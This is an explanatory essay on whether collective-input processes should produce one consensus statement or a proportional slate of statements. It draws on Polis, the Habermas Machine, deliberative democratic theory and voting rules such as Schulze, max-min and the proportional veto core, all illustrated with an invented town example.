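# One Consensus Statement or a Proportional Set of Statements: Choosing the Output of Collective Input

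## The two kinds of output and an example

Public consultations often ask many people an open question and let them answer in their own words. A city may ask its residents what to do about traffic, or an AI company may ask the public how a chatbot should behave. The answers can fill thousands of pages, and the people who must act on them will not read them all, so the process has to produce something short. This can be one statement that represents the whole group or a small set of statements that represent the different positions within it.

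Older methods avoid the problem by restricting who takes part or what they can say. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reviews the familiar trade-offs. Focus groups give detail but are too small to represent a population. Polls reach many people but allow only a few judgments, and the answers change with the wording. Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected residents study a question together, allow real discussion but take a lot of time. Language models ease these limits because they can read free text in bulk, and they can also write the short final text.

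### One text or several

A *consensus statement* is a single text offered as the whole group's position, and it is judged by how widely the participants endorse it. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) describe the task in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* as selecting a statement that finds common ground across a population's differing preferences. They add that "common ground" has no settled meaning when some people like the text much more than others do.

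A *slate* is a fixed number k of statements returned together. Each statement represents a *bloc*, a group of participants whose views are similar enough for one statement to express them well. A slate is proportional when blocs receive statements in proportion to their size. The usual measure is the *quota*, the number of participants divided by k. With 100 participants and four statements, the quota is 25, so 25 people who agree are entitled to one statement and 50 are entitled to two.

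*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) also requires each statement in a slate to express an entire viewpoint on the topic, so a slate is different from a list of the most popular points. Each participant has a claim to one statement that fits their view well, rather than to middling agreement with all of them. The paper considers letting statements cover single aspects of a viewpoint, but finds that this would lead to slates of vague, inoffensive sentences.

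The two outputs also protect minorities differently. Chooi and colleagues point out that a slate can give a minority its guarantee without common ground within each statement, because the minority has a statement of its own. With a single statement, a minority can only influence wording that it shares with everyone else.

### Formats in between

Citizens' assemblies have long published something between a single consensus statement and a proportional set of statements. Česnulaitytė describes the usual procedure in *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a chapter of a 2020 study by the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies). Members vote on their final recommendations, most commonly by majority, and the result is a detailed report, often with a *minority report* that acknowledges opinions without majority support. The fullest minority reports give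 the dissenters' position and reasons.

The threshold for the main text can be higher than a bare majority. newDemocracy's *What is a Citizens' Jury?*, a guide from an Australian foundation that runs such panels, recommends an 80% supermajority for a final decision and allows the report to record minority views. In a jury of 35, seven people could still be outvoted. In the foundation's experience, juries rarely need to vote and are often unanimous, but their members have spent some 40 hours together in a room, unlike respondents to an online consultation.

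A single text with a minority report puts the recommendation first and attaches the dissent, while a slate presents its statements side by side. A third format, the opinion map, shows where participants agree and disagree without producing a joint text. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) lists other possibilities, including rankings of all the submitted ideas that give each bloc its share of the top places, and notes that designers can combine the formats.

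### What a language model adds

Neither kind of output strictly needs a language model. A good clerk can draft a consensus statement, and earlier software could choose a slate from the statements that participants had submitted. Fish and colleagues identify two new abilities that language models add.

A model that has read everyone's answers can write statements that nobody submitted, including options missing from a ballot. For example, the 2016 Brexit referendum offered only the status quo or a clean break with the European Union. Voters could not choose an intermediate arrangement, even if many might have preferred one.

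A model can also predict how a participant would rate a statement, which is useful because participants cannot rate a text that does not exist yet when they fill in the survey, and few would read hundreds of drafts. The *rating* is a number for how well a statement captures one person's view. Fish and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 6, on which a statement captures the view very poorly (0), poorly (1), moderately (2), well (3), very well (4), excellently (5) or exceptionally (6).

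In a test of the predictions, 100 US residents wrote about abortion policy and rated five example statements. OpenAI's GPT-4o then predicted each rating from the rest of that person's answers. Over 500 predictions, the average error was 0.93 points. When two true ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. That is accurate enough to separate people who reject a statement from people who like it, but rather less reliable for telling "very well" from "excellently". GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models can probably do at least this well.

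Grossi argues that filling in missing opinions is democratically questionable in itself, because it attributes to people attitudes they never explicitly agreed to. More accurate predictions would not answer this objection. It applies to both outputs, since designers can use predicted ratings to pick a slate or a single text. For example, the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system, drafts group statements and uses predicted rankings to choose one in a simulated election.

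### How Polis works

Polis, the best-known tool for making opinion maps, dates from 2012, and its core method uses no language model. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), some of whom developed the tool, describe the method in *Polis*. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) examines how the tool worked in 119 real conversations.

An organiser announces a topic and enters some opening statements, a median of 23 in Gelauff's collection. Participants see one short statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. In Gelauff's toy example, about whether cats or dogs make the better pet, one statement is "Dogs are more loyal". Participants cannot reply to a statement but can submit a new one for others to vote on, perhaps that rabbits are undervalued. Moderators may screen new statements.

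The votes form a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Most people vote on only some of the statements, so the software fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out anyone who cast fewer than seven votes.

Polis then applies principal component analysis, a standard technique that reduces many columns to a few while keeping as much of the variation as possible. It keeps two dimensions, so each participant becomes a point on a flat map, and people who voted alike tend to land close together. K-means clustering then divides the points into opinion groups, each around its own centre. The software tries every number of groups from two to five and favours the number that makes them most compact and best separated. For each group, it lists the statements that most distinguish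 its members from everyone else.

Polis also looks for agreement across the groups, with a score called *group-aware consensus*. It estimates each group's approval rate as (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2) and multiplies the rates together, so strong dissent in one group lowers a statement's score whatever the size of that group. Suppose one group has 800 members and another has 200. A statement with 90% approval in the large group and 20% in the small one has 76% support overall, but its score is only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A statement with 60% approval in both groups has less overall support but twice the score, 0.36.

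A 2015 consultation in Taiwan on Uber's legal status illustrates the output. Close to 2,000 people took part, and after moderation and the seven-vote rule, the analysis covered 1,238 participants and 98 statements. Small and colleagues report two distinct groups, one favourable to Uber and one opposed. Both groups wanted drivers to carry liability insurance, and nearly everyone, including taxi drivers, saw a chance to improve all transport services. A poll on whether to allow Uber would have shown the split but could easily have missed the agreement.

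When Polis reports two opinion groups, that may be a fair summary of the votes, but it is weak evidence that the public is divided into two camps. Grossi observes that principal component analysis was not designed for yes-or-no data and that k-means can leave people far from the centre of the group meant to describe them. Gelauff found that about 75% of conversations reported exactly two groups. The software never selects fewer than two, so it will divide even a population in near-total agreement. When Gelauff recomputed the number of groups from the final votes, without starting each calculation from the previous one as the software does, the result matched the reported number in only 70 of 112 conversations. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains Polis, acknowledges in *Opinion Groups* that there is no one "right way" to detect such groups.

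### Three blocs and five statements

In an invented example, a town asks 100 residents what it should do about cars on its main street. Bloc A, with 60 people, wants the street closed to cars. Bloc B, with 25, wants it open, with more parking for the shops. Bloc C, with 15, wants to leave the street as it is and spend the money on the outer districts. The residents rate five statements on the 0-to-6 scale, and everyone within a bloc gives the same ratings.

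| Statement | A (60 people) | B (25 people) | C (15 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a**: close the street to cars | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| **b**: keep it open and add parking by the shops | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| **c**: leave the street alone and invest in the outer districts | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| **m**: close it from midday, build a car park at the edge of the centre, run a bus to the outer districts | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| **v**: make the centre pleasant and easy to reach for everyone | 3 | 3 | 3 |

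Suppose the council receives only one of these texts. If it receives *a*, it learns what most residents want but nothing about the other 40, who rate that text at zero. If it receives *m*, it gets a workable plan that A and B both rate highly, but it can't tell that B's first choice is quite different or that C is lukewarm. If it receives *v*, it gets a sentence that captures everybody's view "well" but that an engineer couldn't build from.

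Now suppose the council receives *a*, *b* and *c* together, with the number of people behind each. It can see what every bloc wants and how large it is. Without the numbers, C would look as big as A. But the council still can't see that *m* exists, or that 85 people would rate it 4 or higher. Nobody's favourite is *m*, so a process that collects only favourites will never find it. A slate could include *m*, but if the slate is short, this may leave one of the blocs without its own statement.

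In real data, the boundaries between blocs are unclear, and one person may give a statement a 4 while another who likes it equally gives it a 5. Tessler and colleagues caution that any method that adds up such numbers assumes that the strength of different people's preferences can be compared, and that participants might exaggerate to gain an advantage. The example ignores these difficulties.

### Four concerns and two purposes

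The first concern is whether the majority dominates. Bloc A can outvote everyone else, so *a* would win every time under some voting rules. Chooi and colleagues worry that the rule used in the Habermas Machine will readily override a minority in favor of a slight majority.

A minority can influence a statement without its position being visible in it, although people often confuse influence with visibility. B influenced *m*, which includes a car park and open mornings, but someone who read only *m* would not know that anyone wanted the street open all day.

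Another question is whether a decision-maker can use the result. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, ran a platform on which AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users and settle on one statement. They compared ten ways of producing that statement across ten deliberations, with two language models as judges. They concluded that representativeness and actionability trade off, because a text close to everyone tends towards generic language, while a text that names an actor or a deadline loses some support. A model prompted to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9 out of 5 for actionability with the two judges, against 2.2 and 1.5 for the text that won the agents' vote. It is less certain how much representativeness the specific text loses. With one judge, it was more representative than a plain baseline text in only 26% of clear comparisons. With the other, the figure was 87%, not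 far below the 93% for the text that won the vote. So *v* may be a common but avoidable failure of single texts.

The last concern is whether the format suits its purpose. Some processes exist to make or recommend a decision, and others to describe what people think. Česnulaitytė similarly distinguishes processes for informed recommendations from processes for citizen opinion. A citizens' assembly meets for 18.8 days on average and produces detailed collective recommendations. A deliberative poll, which surveys people before and after they discuss an issue, takes 1.6 days and shows their opinions and how these changed. Software differs in the same way. Grossi notes that LiquidFeedback includes voting on decisions, while Polis only gathers information. Small and colleagues call the product of Polis "descriptive but actionable information", meant to feed later stages. In Taiwan, those stages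 were face-to-face talks and eventually legislation.

Confusion starts when a council uses one kind of output for the other's purpose. OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, the study's summary, asks authorities to commit publicly to responding to recommendations or acting on them. A council can do that with *m*. If it then publishes *m* as "what residents think", it misdescribes the town, because *m* is no resident's first choice. The opposite mistake is to treat *a*, *b* and *c* as a recommendation. The town has one main street and cannot carry out all three, so the bargaining passes from the residents to the councillors, who can pick whichever statement they already preferred.

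## Arguments from democratic theory about agreement as a goal

Political theorists argued about whether a group should aim for agreement long before software could draft consensus statements. The main parties are deliberative democrats and their critics. Deliberative democrats hold that a decision is legitimate when the people subject to it can discuss it and give one another reasons. Few theorists on either side had slates of statements in mind, so it takes some interpretation to tell which output each argument supports.

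### Reasons to seek one shared text

Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, trace the appeal of consensus back to Rousseau. If everyone agrees to a rule, everyone can obey it and remain free, because it demands only what each person already wants. The philosopher Joshua Cohen proposed a weaker test, under which an outcome is legitimate if it *could* win free and reasoned agreement among equals, even if they never actually agree to it.

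Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), the German philosopher after whom Google DeepMind named its Habermas Machine, gave the ideal of agreement its best-known form. In his account, people try to reach an understanding by offering reasons that others could accept, and only the better argument should persuade anyone. A law is legitimate if all citizens could assent to it in such a discussion. As Revel and Pénigaud (2025) explain in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Habermas divides deliberation into two tracks. In cafés, associations and newspapers, people explore problems without having to decide anything. Parliaments, courts and agencies then turn public opinion into binding decisions and justify them to citizens.

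This supports a single text when an institution has to enact one law and people have exchanged reasons. It gives much less support to a text computed from the answers of people who never heard each other. In the main street example, the compromise *m* would have a real claim to legitimacy if the shopkeepers and the supporters of closure had reached it by arguing with each other, but if software finds *m* by comparing 100 predicted ratings, it is only a guess at where such an argument might end.

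The American theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson start from moral disagreements that discussion may never remove, such as the one over abortion. They ask citizens to practise reciprocity by giving reasons that opponents can accept, not just reasons that serve their own side. They also ask citizens to *economize on disagreement* by justifying a position in the way that rejects as little as possible of what the other side believes. A resident who wants the street closed could appeal to children's safety, which shopkeepers also care about, and leave out the claim that drivers are selfish. A joint text encourages this restraint, while a bloc that writes its own statement for a slate has no particular reason to practise it. The joint text can still record whatever disagreement remains.

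Another argument is that agreement gives a group power. The designers of the Habermas Machine call agreement "a prerequisite to act collectively" (quoted in Palomo Hernández, *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, 2025), and a group that takes a single position is supposedly harder to ignore. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit offer a possible reason. A union or a church can act as an agent partly because it maintains a coherent position, so others know what to expect from it. A council can bargain with such a group, which it couldn't do if all it had was a slate of statements.

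A single text does not, however, turn its contributors into a group. Revel and Pénigaud compare citizens' assemblies with judgments that AI systems generate from separate contributions, and they call the assemblies the clear winner on collective agency. Assembly members form bonds, see themselves as a group and take responsibility for their proposals. People who answer a questionnaire separately do none of this, so only the content of the resulting text can attract attention to it. The argument from power therefore supports a single text when an assembly or a union makes a recommendation, but it is weak for an online consultation, where there may be no one to defend the text if the council shelves it.

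### Conflict, and who is at ease in debate

The Belgian theorist Chantal Mouffe regards conflict as a permanent part of politics. She calls the aim of a universal rational consensus "the real threat to democracy", because appeals to rationality can hide violence. She wants people to treat opponents as adversaries with legitimate positions rather than as enemies. By this standard, the council should not publish *m* as the town's agreed position, because that would make an ongoing dispute look settled.

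Mouffe's argument therefore favours a slate or a map over a single text for describing opinion, but it does not make either of them neutral. Revel and Pénigaud point out that theorists in this tradition regard no dividing line between groups as neutral, and a slate draws such lines. Whoever sets the number of statements at three also decides that the town has at most three positions worth printing. Mouffe's argument also offers little to a council that has to make a decision. Dryzek and Niemeyer remark that theorists of this school see democracy more as living together in open-ended conversation than as reaching collective decisions.

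The American philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that in the search for unity, appeals to the common good easily equate it with the interests of the powerful, and disadvantaged people are told to put their own "particular" concerns aside. She also thought that deliberation rewards a style of argument aimed at winning, which suits well-educated and well-off men and pushes out other forms of speech, such as personal stories. In *Against Deliberation* (1997), the American political scientist Lynn Sanders similarly argued that some people are better at presenting their views as reasonable arguments, and that listeners take some speakers more seriously than others whatever they say. She suggested giving more room to testimony, in which people give their own perspective without first having to find what they share with everyone else.

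A slate relieves the pressure to agree, because the 15 residents who want the money spent on the outer districts can make their claim in full, without trimming it to suit the other 85. The objection about style is harder to answer. Private written contributions help because, as Revel and Pénigaud note, nobody can dominate through status or rhetorical skill. But a language model still has to interpret what people write, and Tessler and colleagues warn that models may predict preferences less accurately for people who struggle to express their views or who write in non-standard English. Such errors would distort a slate as well as a single text. A model that condenses 25 people's stories into one policy paragraph also removes the kind of speech Young wanted to protect, even if the paragraph accurately states the policy they want.

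Mouffe and Young both set limits on pluralism. Mouffe rejects differences that subordinate other people, and Young wants participants to turn private desires into appeals to justice. Dryzek and Niemeyer conclude that even the critics of consensus need some agreement about which claims belong in the debate.

### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

Dryzek and Niemeyer call this kind of agreement *meta-consensus*. People can have it and still disagree about what to do. It comes in three kinds, each corresponding to a kind of ordinary consensus.

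| Subject | Ordinary consensus | Meta-consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Everyone ranks the same values first | Everyone accepts the disputed values as legitimate |
| Beliefs | Everyone expects the same effects from a policy | Everyone accepts the disputed beliefs as credible |
| Preferences | Everyone wants the same option | Everyone agrees on which options are in play and how the choice is structured |

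Their main example is the Bloomfield Track, a road through World Heritage rainforest in the far north of Australia. One group, the "Pragmatists", put the local community's needs first, believed the road served them and wanted to keep it. The "Preservationists" put the environment first, believed the road harmed it and wanted to close the road. The "Optimists" also put the environment first but believed the road helped it, for example because tourism raised the region's profile, so they too wanted to keep the road.

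A single statement in favour of keeping the road would satisfy both the Optimists and the Pragmatists but hide how little they have in common. Evidence of damage to the forest might change the Optimists' minds but not the Pragmatists'. A slate would show this difference if it gave reasons as well as conclusions. With conclusions alone, two of its three statements would look alike.

A citizens' jury of 12 people considered five options for the track, from sealing it with bitumen to closing it. At first, no option was the first choice of more than four jurors, and stabilising the road's steep slopes would have beaten every other option in a head-to-head vote. By the end, seven jurors wanted closure, and closure would have beaten every other option. A program that picked the most acceptable option from the jurors' opening views would probably have recommended stabilisation, a middle course that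 the jury abandoned after discussion. Any output based on first impressions has this problem, and a slate of the opening positions would have been just as out of date.

The jurors still disagreed about the road, but they came to agree that the real choice was between closing it and all the other options. Agreeing on the structure of a choice helps when a group votes, because with three or more options majorities can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Whoever controls the order of the votes can then control the result. Reducing the choice to two options removes the problem. So does agreeing that the options lie along a single line, such as how much access each one allows, if everyone likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite.

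Dryzek and Niemeyer describe a harder case from Colorado, where a mediator brought together 60 to 70 people to advise the state on HIV and AIDS. They included gay activists, people with AIDS and fundamentalist Christians who campaigned against gay rights. The activists wanted to treat AIDS as a public health issue, while the fundamentalists saw it as entirely a moral one. When a discussion of whether being gay was a lifestyle choice threatened to get out of control, the mediator suggested that everyone go home. After months of meetings, the group agreed in writing that prevention methods should suit the range of moral perspectives in a community. It recommended both moral education in schools and sexually explicit material for gay men, although each side still objected to one of the two.

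The Colorado group produced one text and a set of recommendations without agreeing on the underlying values. Meta-consensus can therefore support a single text when the purpose is to recommend something and the options can coexist. When the purpose is to describe opinion, meta-consensus justifies a set of statements or a map of disagreement. Participants can endorse the whole set as a fair account of the legitimate positions, disputed facts and available options, even though each prefers a different statement in it.

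A proportional slate does not by itself show that people accept rival statements as legitimate, because a program can find the blocs without any of them reading the others' statements. Organisers would have to show people the whole slate and ask. Some would say no, and proportionality would then conflict with meta-consensus, because a quota gives a statement to any bloc that is large enough, whatever it wants, while meta-consensus always excludes something. Dryzek and Niemeyer collect seven tests for whether a value belongs in a meta-consensus from Mouffe, Young and the American theorist William Connolly, including that the value must not deny other people's identity or subordinate them. They still consider the Colorado agreement valuable, although it passes only three of the tests.

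Politicians can also manufacture a meta-consensus. Before a deliberative poll on whether Australia should become a republic, people's preferences lined up along a single dimension. Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest that campaigners had created this alignment by portraying the proposed republic as elitist. After deliberation, the main dimension ran from republican to monarchist. An opinion map drawn before deliberation could have shown the campaign's framing as if it were the natural shape of public opinion.

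### Whether AI consensus tools misread Habermas

The designers of the Habermas Machine explained its name by citing Habermas's idea that agreement emerges when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. Palomo Hernández thinks this misunderstands Habermas, for whom an orientation towards agreement is an attitude that participants bring to a discussion. They have it if they are open to persuasion rather than only trying to impose a position, whether or not they end up agreeing. In a 2022 essay, Habermas called consensus "unattainable", but the machine has to output an agreement and cannot report that the positions are irreconcilable. Its users also write and rank statements in private, so they never respond to one another's reasons.

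Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025), also evaluates the system against Habermas's theory. He accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces, how morally inclusive it is, and what idea of rationality underlies it.

*Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) criticizes Polis and its developers' experiments with language models. Connor, a linguistic anthropologist, argues that the developers have turned consensus from something people achieve by talking into a pattern that a computer finds in their votes. A civic association near Amsterdam gave up on Polis after one trial for roughly this reason. Its leader told Connor that the software had identified consensus among statements with "no substantive connections" to one another. Connor expects language models to add "illusions of consensus", generic sentences that many people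 can accept but that are unconnected to any real conflict. Much of this criticism also applies to slates, because if votes on isolated statements are a poor guide to what people think, sorting the voters into three blocs does not improve the evidence.

Tessler and colleagues, several of whom built the Habermas Machine, defined its goal more loosely in 2026. They take "common ground" from linguistics, where it means the propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe them. A statement of common ground can begin "We believe", as in their experiments. It can also take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y" and serve as the agenda for the next discussion. They connect this form with both Mouffe's legitimate differences and Gutmann and Thompson's economizing. The outputs are proposals that participants may criticise, revise or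 reject. (Tessler and colleagues use "meta-consensus" differently from Dryzek and Niemeyer, for accepting an outcome because the process was fair.)

This answers one of Palomo Hernández's objections, because a tool of this kind does not have to manufacture agreement on the question itself. In the town example, it could report that residents want a centre that is easy to reach but disagree about whether cars should use the main street. That report would be more accurate than the bland *v*, but it would still leave out how many people hold each view unless someone added the numbers.

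The participants still don't talk to each other, which Tessler and colleagues concede may deprive them of trust and empathy. Also, in the machine's simulated election, a candidate statement that spells out the disagreement has to compete with statements that gloss over it. Tessler and colleagues warn that optimising for endorsement in large groups could lead to short, bland statements. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes requiring every candidate statement to include a "tension" line that names the unresolved conflicts of values. Designers who want the "agrees on X, disagrees on Y" format would probably need a rule like this.

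### A picture of the collective will that does not bind

Revel and Pénigaud argue that there is no single correct collective will for a tool to find. Part of their argument comes from voting theory, which shows that defensible voting rules can pick different winners from the same preferences. Suppose four voters rank three options a, b, c, two rank them b, c, a, and one ranks them c, b, a. Option a wins a plurality vote with four of the seven first choices. Under the Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, b wins with 9 points to a's 8. What people say they want also depends on how they are asked, for example whether the vote is secret or public.

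On this view, any method can offer at best a "reasonable representation" of the collective will. The representation has to respond to real changes in what people want, but it remains an interpretation and may be wrong. Revel and Pénigaud compare it to a compass, which shows directions without prescribing a route. They place AI-generated judgments in Habermas's informal track, where the judgments can reveal hidden common ground or irreconcilable differences. They reject any binding use of these judgments.

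One argument from democratic theory is that everyone can see how a vote counts people equally, but hardly anyone can check how a language model weighed the paragraph they wrote. Another is that a model cannot be held accountable for its output as an elected official can. A third is that if people believe a system knows exactly what the public wants, someone can silence opponents by claiming to act on a will that those opponents share.

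That last danger is greater with a single text, because a slate at least shows that opponents exist. This favours a slate, a map or a statement of both agreement and disagreement when the goal is discovery. A single text such as *m* can still help by revealing an overlooked compromise. The reasons against binding use also apply to a slate, because a model may have written the statements and predicted the ratings that gave each bloc its place on it.

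Such outputs may be hard to keep advisory. Revel and Pénigaud warn that politicians could use them to justify decisions after the fact, and a council can do this without declaring a text binding. If the town's council likes *m*, it can instead publish the statement as a proposal, alongside each bloc's ratings, and let residents argue about it. The councillors would then vote in public and give their own reasons, so that residents who dislike the result know whom to hold responsible.

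## What theorems guarantee when there is one statement

The voting rule also determines which text becomes "the consensus statement". In the main street example, three well-known rules pick three different winners.

The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, depends only on how each person ranks the statements, not on the size of their ratings. It compares the statements two at a time, and a statement that beats every other wins overall. (If majorities form a cycle, the method compares the strength of the chains of victories linking the statements.) All 60 people in bloc A like *a* best, so *a* wins every contest by at least 60 to 40. It would still win if the bloc had only 51 members. Schulze is a *majoritarian rule*, meaning that if a majority agrees on a favourite, that statement always wins.

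Statement *m* has the highest mean rating, 4.3, compared with 3.6 for *a*. A *max-min rule* ranks statements only by the rating from their least satisfied participant. It picks *v*, whose lowest rating is 3, compared with 2 for *m* and 0 for *a*.

| Rule | Winner | Rating by A (60) | Rating by B (25) | Rating by C (15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulze | *a* | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest mean | *m* | 5 | 4 | 2 |
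| Max-min | *v* | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Blocs B and C both lose badly under Schulze, but B does best under the mean and C under max-min, so they would not agree on a replacement. The mean is also easy to manipulate. If the members of A pretended to rate *m* at 3 instead of 5, the mean for *m* would fall to 3.1 and *a* would win.

In practice the rules may differ less. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, described a predecessor of the Habermas Machine that drafted 16 statements and chose the one with the highest predicted mean agreement. They compared rules ranging from the mean to max-min and found no reliable difference in participants' average or lowest agreement. This may be because the 16 drafts came from one model and were too similar for the choice of rule to matter.

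### Why max-min favours vague text

Under max-min, one low rating can rule out a text, and every concrete promise gives somebody a reason to rate it low. This risk grows with the size of the group. Suppose each reader independently has a 5% chance of strongly rejecting a specific proposal. The chance that nobody rejects it is 77% in a group of five but 0.6% in a group of 100. A sentence like *v* avoids this risk because it makes no specific promise.

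For a similar reason, *Agora* (2026), which describes a tool for practising consensus-finding with AI personas, scores a statement's quality separately from its support. Under its scoring guide, an ambiguous sentence such as "the wage should be fair" may be popular but of low quality.

But max-min can also choose a specific statement. If someone redrafted *m* with more money for the outer districts, so that C rated it 4 and the other blocs still rated it at least 4, it would beat *v*. The vague text wins when nobody has drafted a specific one that everyone finds acceptable. A harder problem is that any one resident who rated *m* at 0 could keep it from winning, even if the other 99 loved it.

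### The proportional veto core

The economist Hervé Moulin proposed a compromise in 1981 between the power of one person under max-min and the powerlessness of a 40% minority under Schulze. In his *proportional veto core*, a coalition's power to block a statement grows with its size. A coalition can block a statement if its share of the voters, plus the share of all statements that every member prefers to that one, exceeds 100%. The core contains every statement that no coalition can block. Chooi and colleagues propose the core as the definition of "common ground".

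In the example, the blocs rank the statements as follows, from best to worst:

- A: *a*, *m*, *v*, *b*, *c*
- B: *b*, *m*, *v*, *c*, *a*
- C: *c*, *v*, *m*, *b*, *a*

With five statements of equal weight, each counts for 20%. The table shows the strongest coalition against each statement.

| Statement | Coalition | What its members all prefer | Voters + statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | B and C | *b*, *c*, *m*, *v* | 40% + 80% = 120% |
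| *b* | A | *a*, *m*, *v* | 60% + 60% = 120% |
| *c* | A and B | *b*, *m*, *v* | 85% + 60% = 145% |
| *v* | A and B | *m* | 85% + 20% = 105% |
| *m* | none succeeds | | |

Only *m* remains unblocked. Bloc A comes closest to blocking it on its own, but its 60% of the voters and the 20% for *a* total only 80%.

B could have blocked *a* without C, because 25% and 80% add up to 105%. Kizilkaya and Kempe (2023) note in *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* that, in general, the core never contains a statement that more than 1 in k voters rank last, where k is the number of statements. Here the limit is 20 people. Bloc C has only 15, so it cannot block anything alone and has to accept *m*, although it would prefer *v*.

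Every resident likes something better than *m*, but no two blocs agree on what. The requirement that a coalition prefer the *same* alternatives is essential, as *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2025) shows with an example. One voter ranks three candidates x, y, z, and another ranks them z, y, x. The first voter can veto z and the second can veto x. If they could also veto y together because each prefers *some* other candidate, no candidate would be left.

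Moulin proved that with a finite list of statements, the core always contains at least one. A simple procedure finds one by starting with one more statement than there are voters and having each voter in turn strike out the remaining statement they like least. The final statement left is in the core. To see why, consider what happens if k of the n voters all prefer some set of statements to the final one. Each of them struck out a statement they liked less than the final one, so the set contains none of the k statements they struck out. It also excludes the final statement, which leaves at most n − k of the n + 1 statements, too few for k voters to block with.

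Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, found an algorithm that quickly checks whether a given statement is in the core without examining every coalition. Examining them all would be impractical, since 100 residents can form more than 10<sup>30</sup> coalitions.

The veto core protects every coalition, including those that nobody has identified, while Polis's group-aware consensus score protects only the opinion groups that the software has found. However, the veto core only keeps out what a group most dislikes and doesn't make the group's own position visible.

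### When there is no complete list of statements

A language model can write any number of statements, so nobody can list them all. Chooi and colleagues therefore replace the share of statements with the probability that a new draft from the model falls within the set that the coalition prefers. They also have to loosen the requirement, because the core can now be empty. For example, if the possible statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and everyone prefers higher numbers, then everyone will prefer the next statement to whichever one the council chooses.

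The looser version lets a coalition block a statement only if the two shares add up to more than 100% plus some slack, epsilon (ε). A statement's *critical epsilon* is the smallest slack at which no coalition can block it, so lower is better. In the town example, it is the amount by which the total in the last column exceeds 100%: 0.05 for *v*, 0.20 for *a* and *b*, and 0.45 for *c*. For *m* it is 0. The bland *v* scores almost as well as *m*, so a statement can have a low critical epsilon without being useful.

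The algorithm for finding a good statement resembles the striking-out procedure. The model writes a large batch of drafts. The software picks a participant at random, asks which remaining draft they like least, removes it, and repeats until one is left. Each removal uses one participant's answer, so a small batch means a small sample, which may not represent the participants. With the town's five statements, the software would ask only four residents. There is a 13% chance that all four would come from bloc A and strike out everything except *a*.

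Chooi and colleagues prove that the necessary number of drafts and questions grows roughly as 1/ε², where ε is the slack, so halving the slack roughly quadruples the number needed. This number does not depend on how many people participate, so a country needs no larger sample than a town. For a slack of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 10,800 drafts. Only 30 drafts would be enough to *contain* a good statement with the same confidence. The rest are needed to identify it, because the answer can depend on a slight majority among the voters or on which text the model writes slightly more often. Detecting such a small difference takes many samples, just as detecting a slightly biased coin takes many tosses. No algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

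People cannot pick their least favourite from thousands of texts. They could compare two at a time, but the simplest method would take about 58 million comparisons for a batch of 10,800. A language model would have to predict nearly all the answers, and the guarantee would then apply to the predicted preferences, not necessarily to the real ones. Much smaller samples may be enough in practice, as they were in tests with simulated voters.

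### The choice of drafts can decide the winner

The veto core measures a coalition's power against the supply of statements, so whoever controls the supply affects the result. Changing the weights of the five statements can put any of the three earlier winners in the core, even if the residents' rankings stay the same.

| Source of the weights | *a* | *b* | *c* | *m* | *v* | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
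| All five count equally | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | *m* |
| Each resident's favourite | 60% | 25% | 15% | 0% | 0% | *a* |
| Each resident's top two | 30% | 12.5% | 7.5% | 42.5% | 7.5% | *m* |
| A model that mostly writes bland text | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 88% | *v* |

When the weights follow people's favourites, bloc A has 60% of the voters and 60% of the statements, which is enough to block everything but *a*. This is a serious weakness because one method Chooi and colleagues suggest is to have the model write from a random participant's perspective. Real members of A would write different texts, and the other blocs could block the harshest of them. But if A's members preferred all their own texts to the compromise *m*, *m* would still lose, so in a sharply divided town the veto core can be close to majority rule.

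*k-Approval Veto* (2025) makes the weighting adjustable. Each statement's weight depends on how many voters place it among their top k choices. Raising k shifts the rule from favouring overall welfare towards protecting minorities. When k includes every statement, the weights are equal, as in Moulin's original version. In the town, raising k from 1 to 2 changes the result from *a* to *m*.

Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the source of the drafts must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest that a language model may often be neutral enough, particularly a base model, which has not yet been trained to be an assistant and seems to be more politically moderate. Few residents could check a model's neutrality for themselves.

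### Whether near-identical statements should count once

The Habermas Machine uses Schulze for a different reason. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, wanted a rule with *independence of clones*, so that very similar statements would not split the vote. A model asked for 16 drafts will often produce several with almost the same meaning, and under some voting rules these can lose because they divide their supporters. If the residents voted only for their favourite and the ballot contained three versions of *a*, bloc A might split into three groups of 20, and *b* would win with 25 votes.

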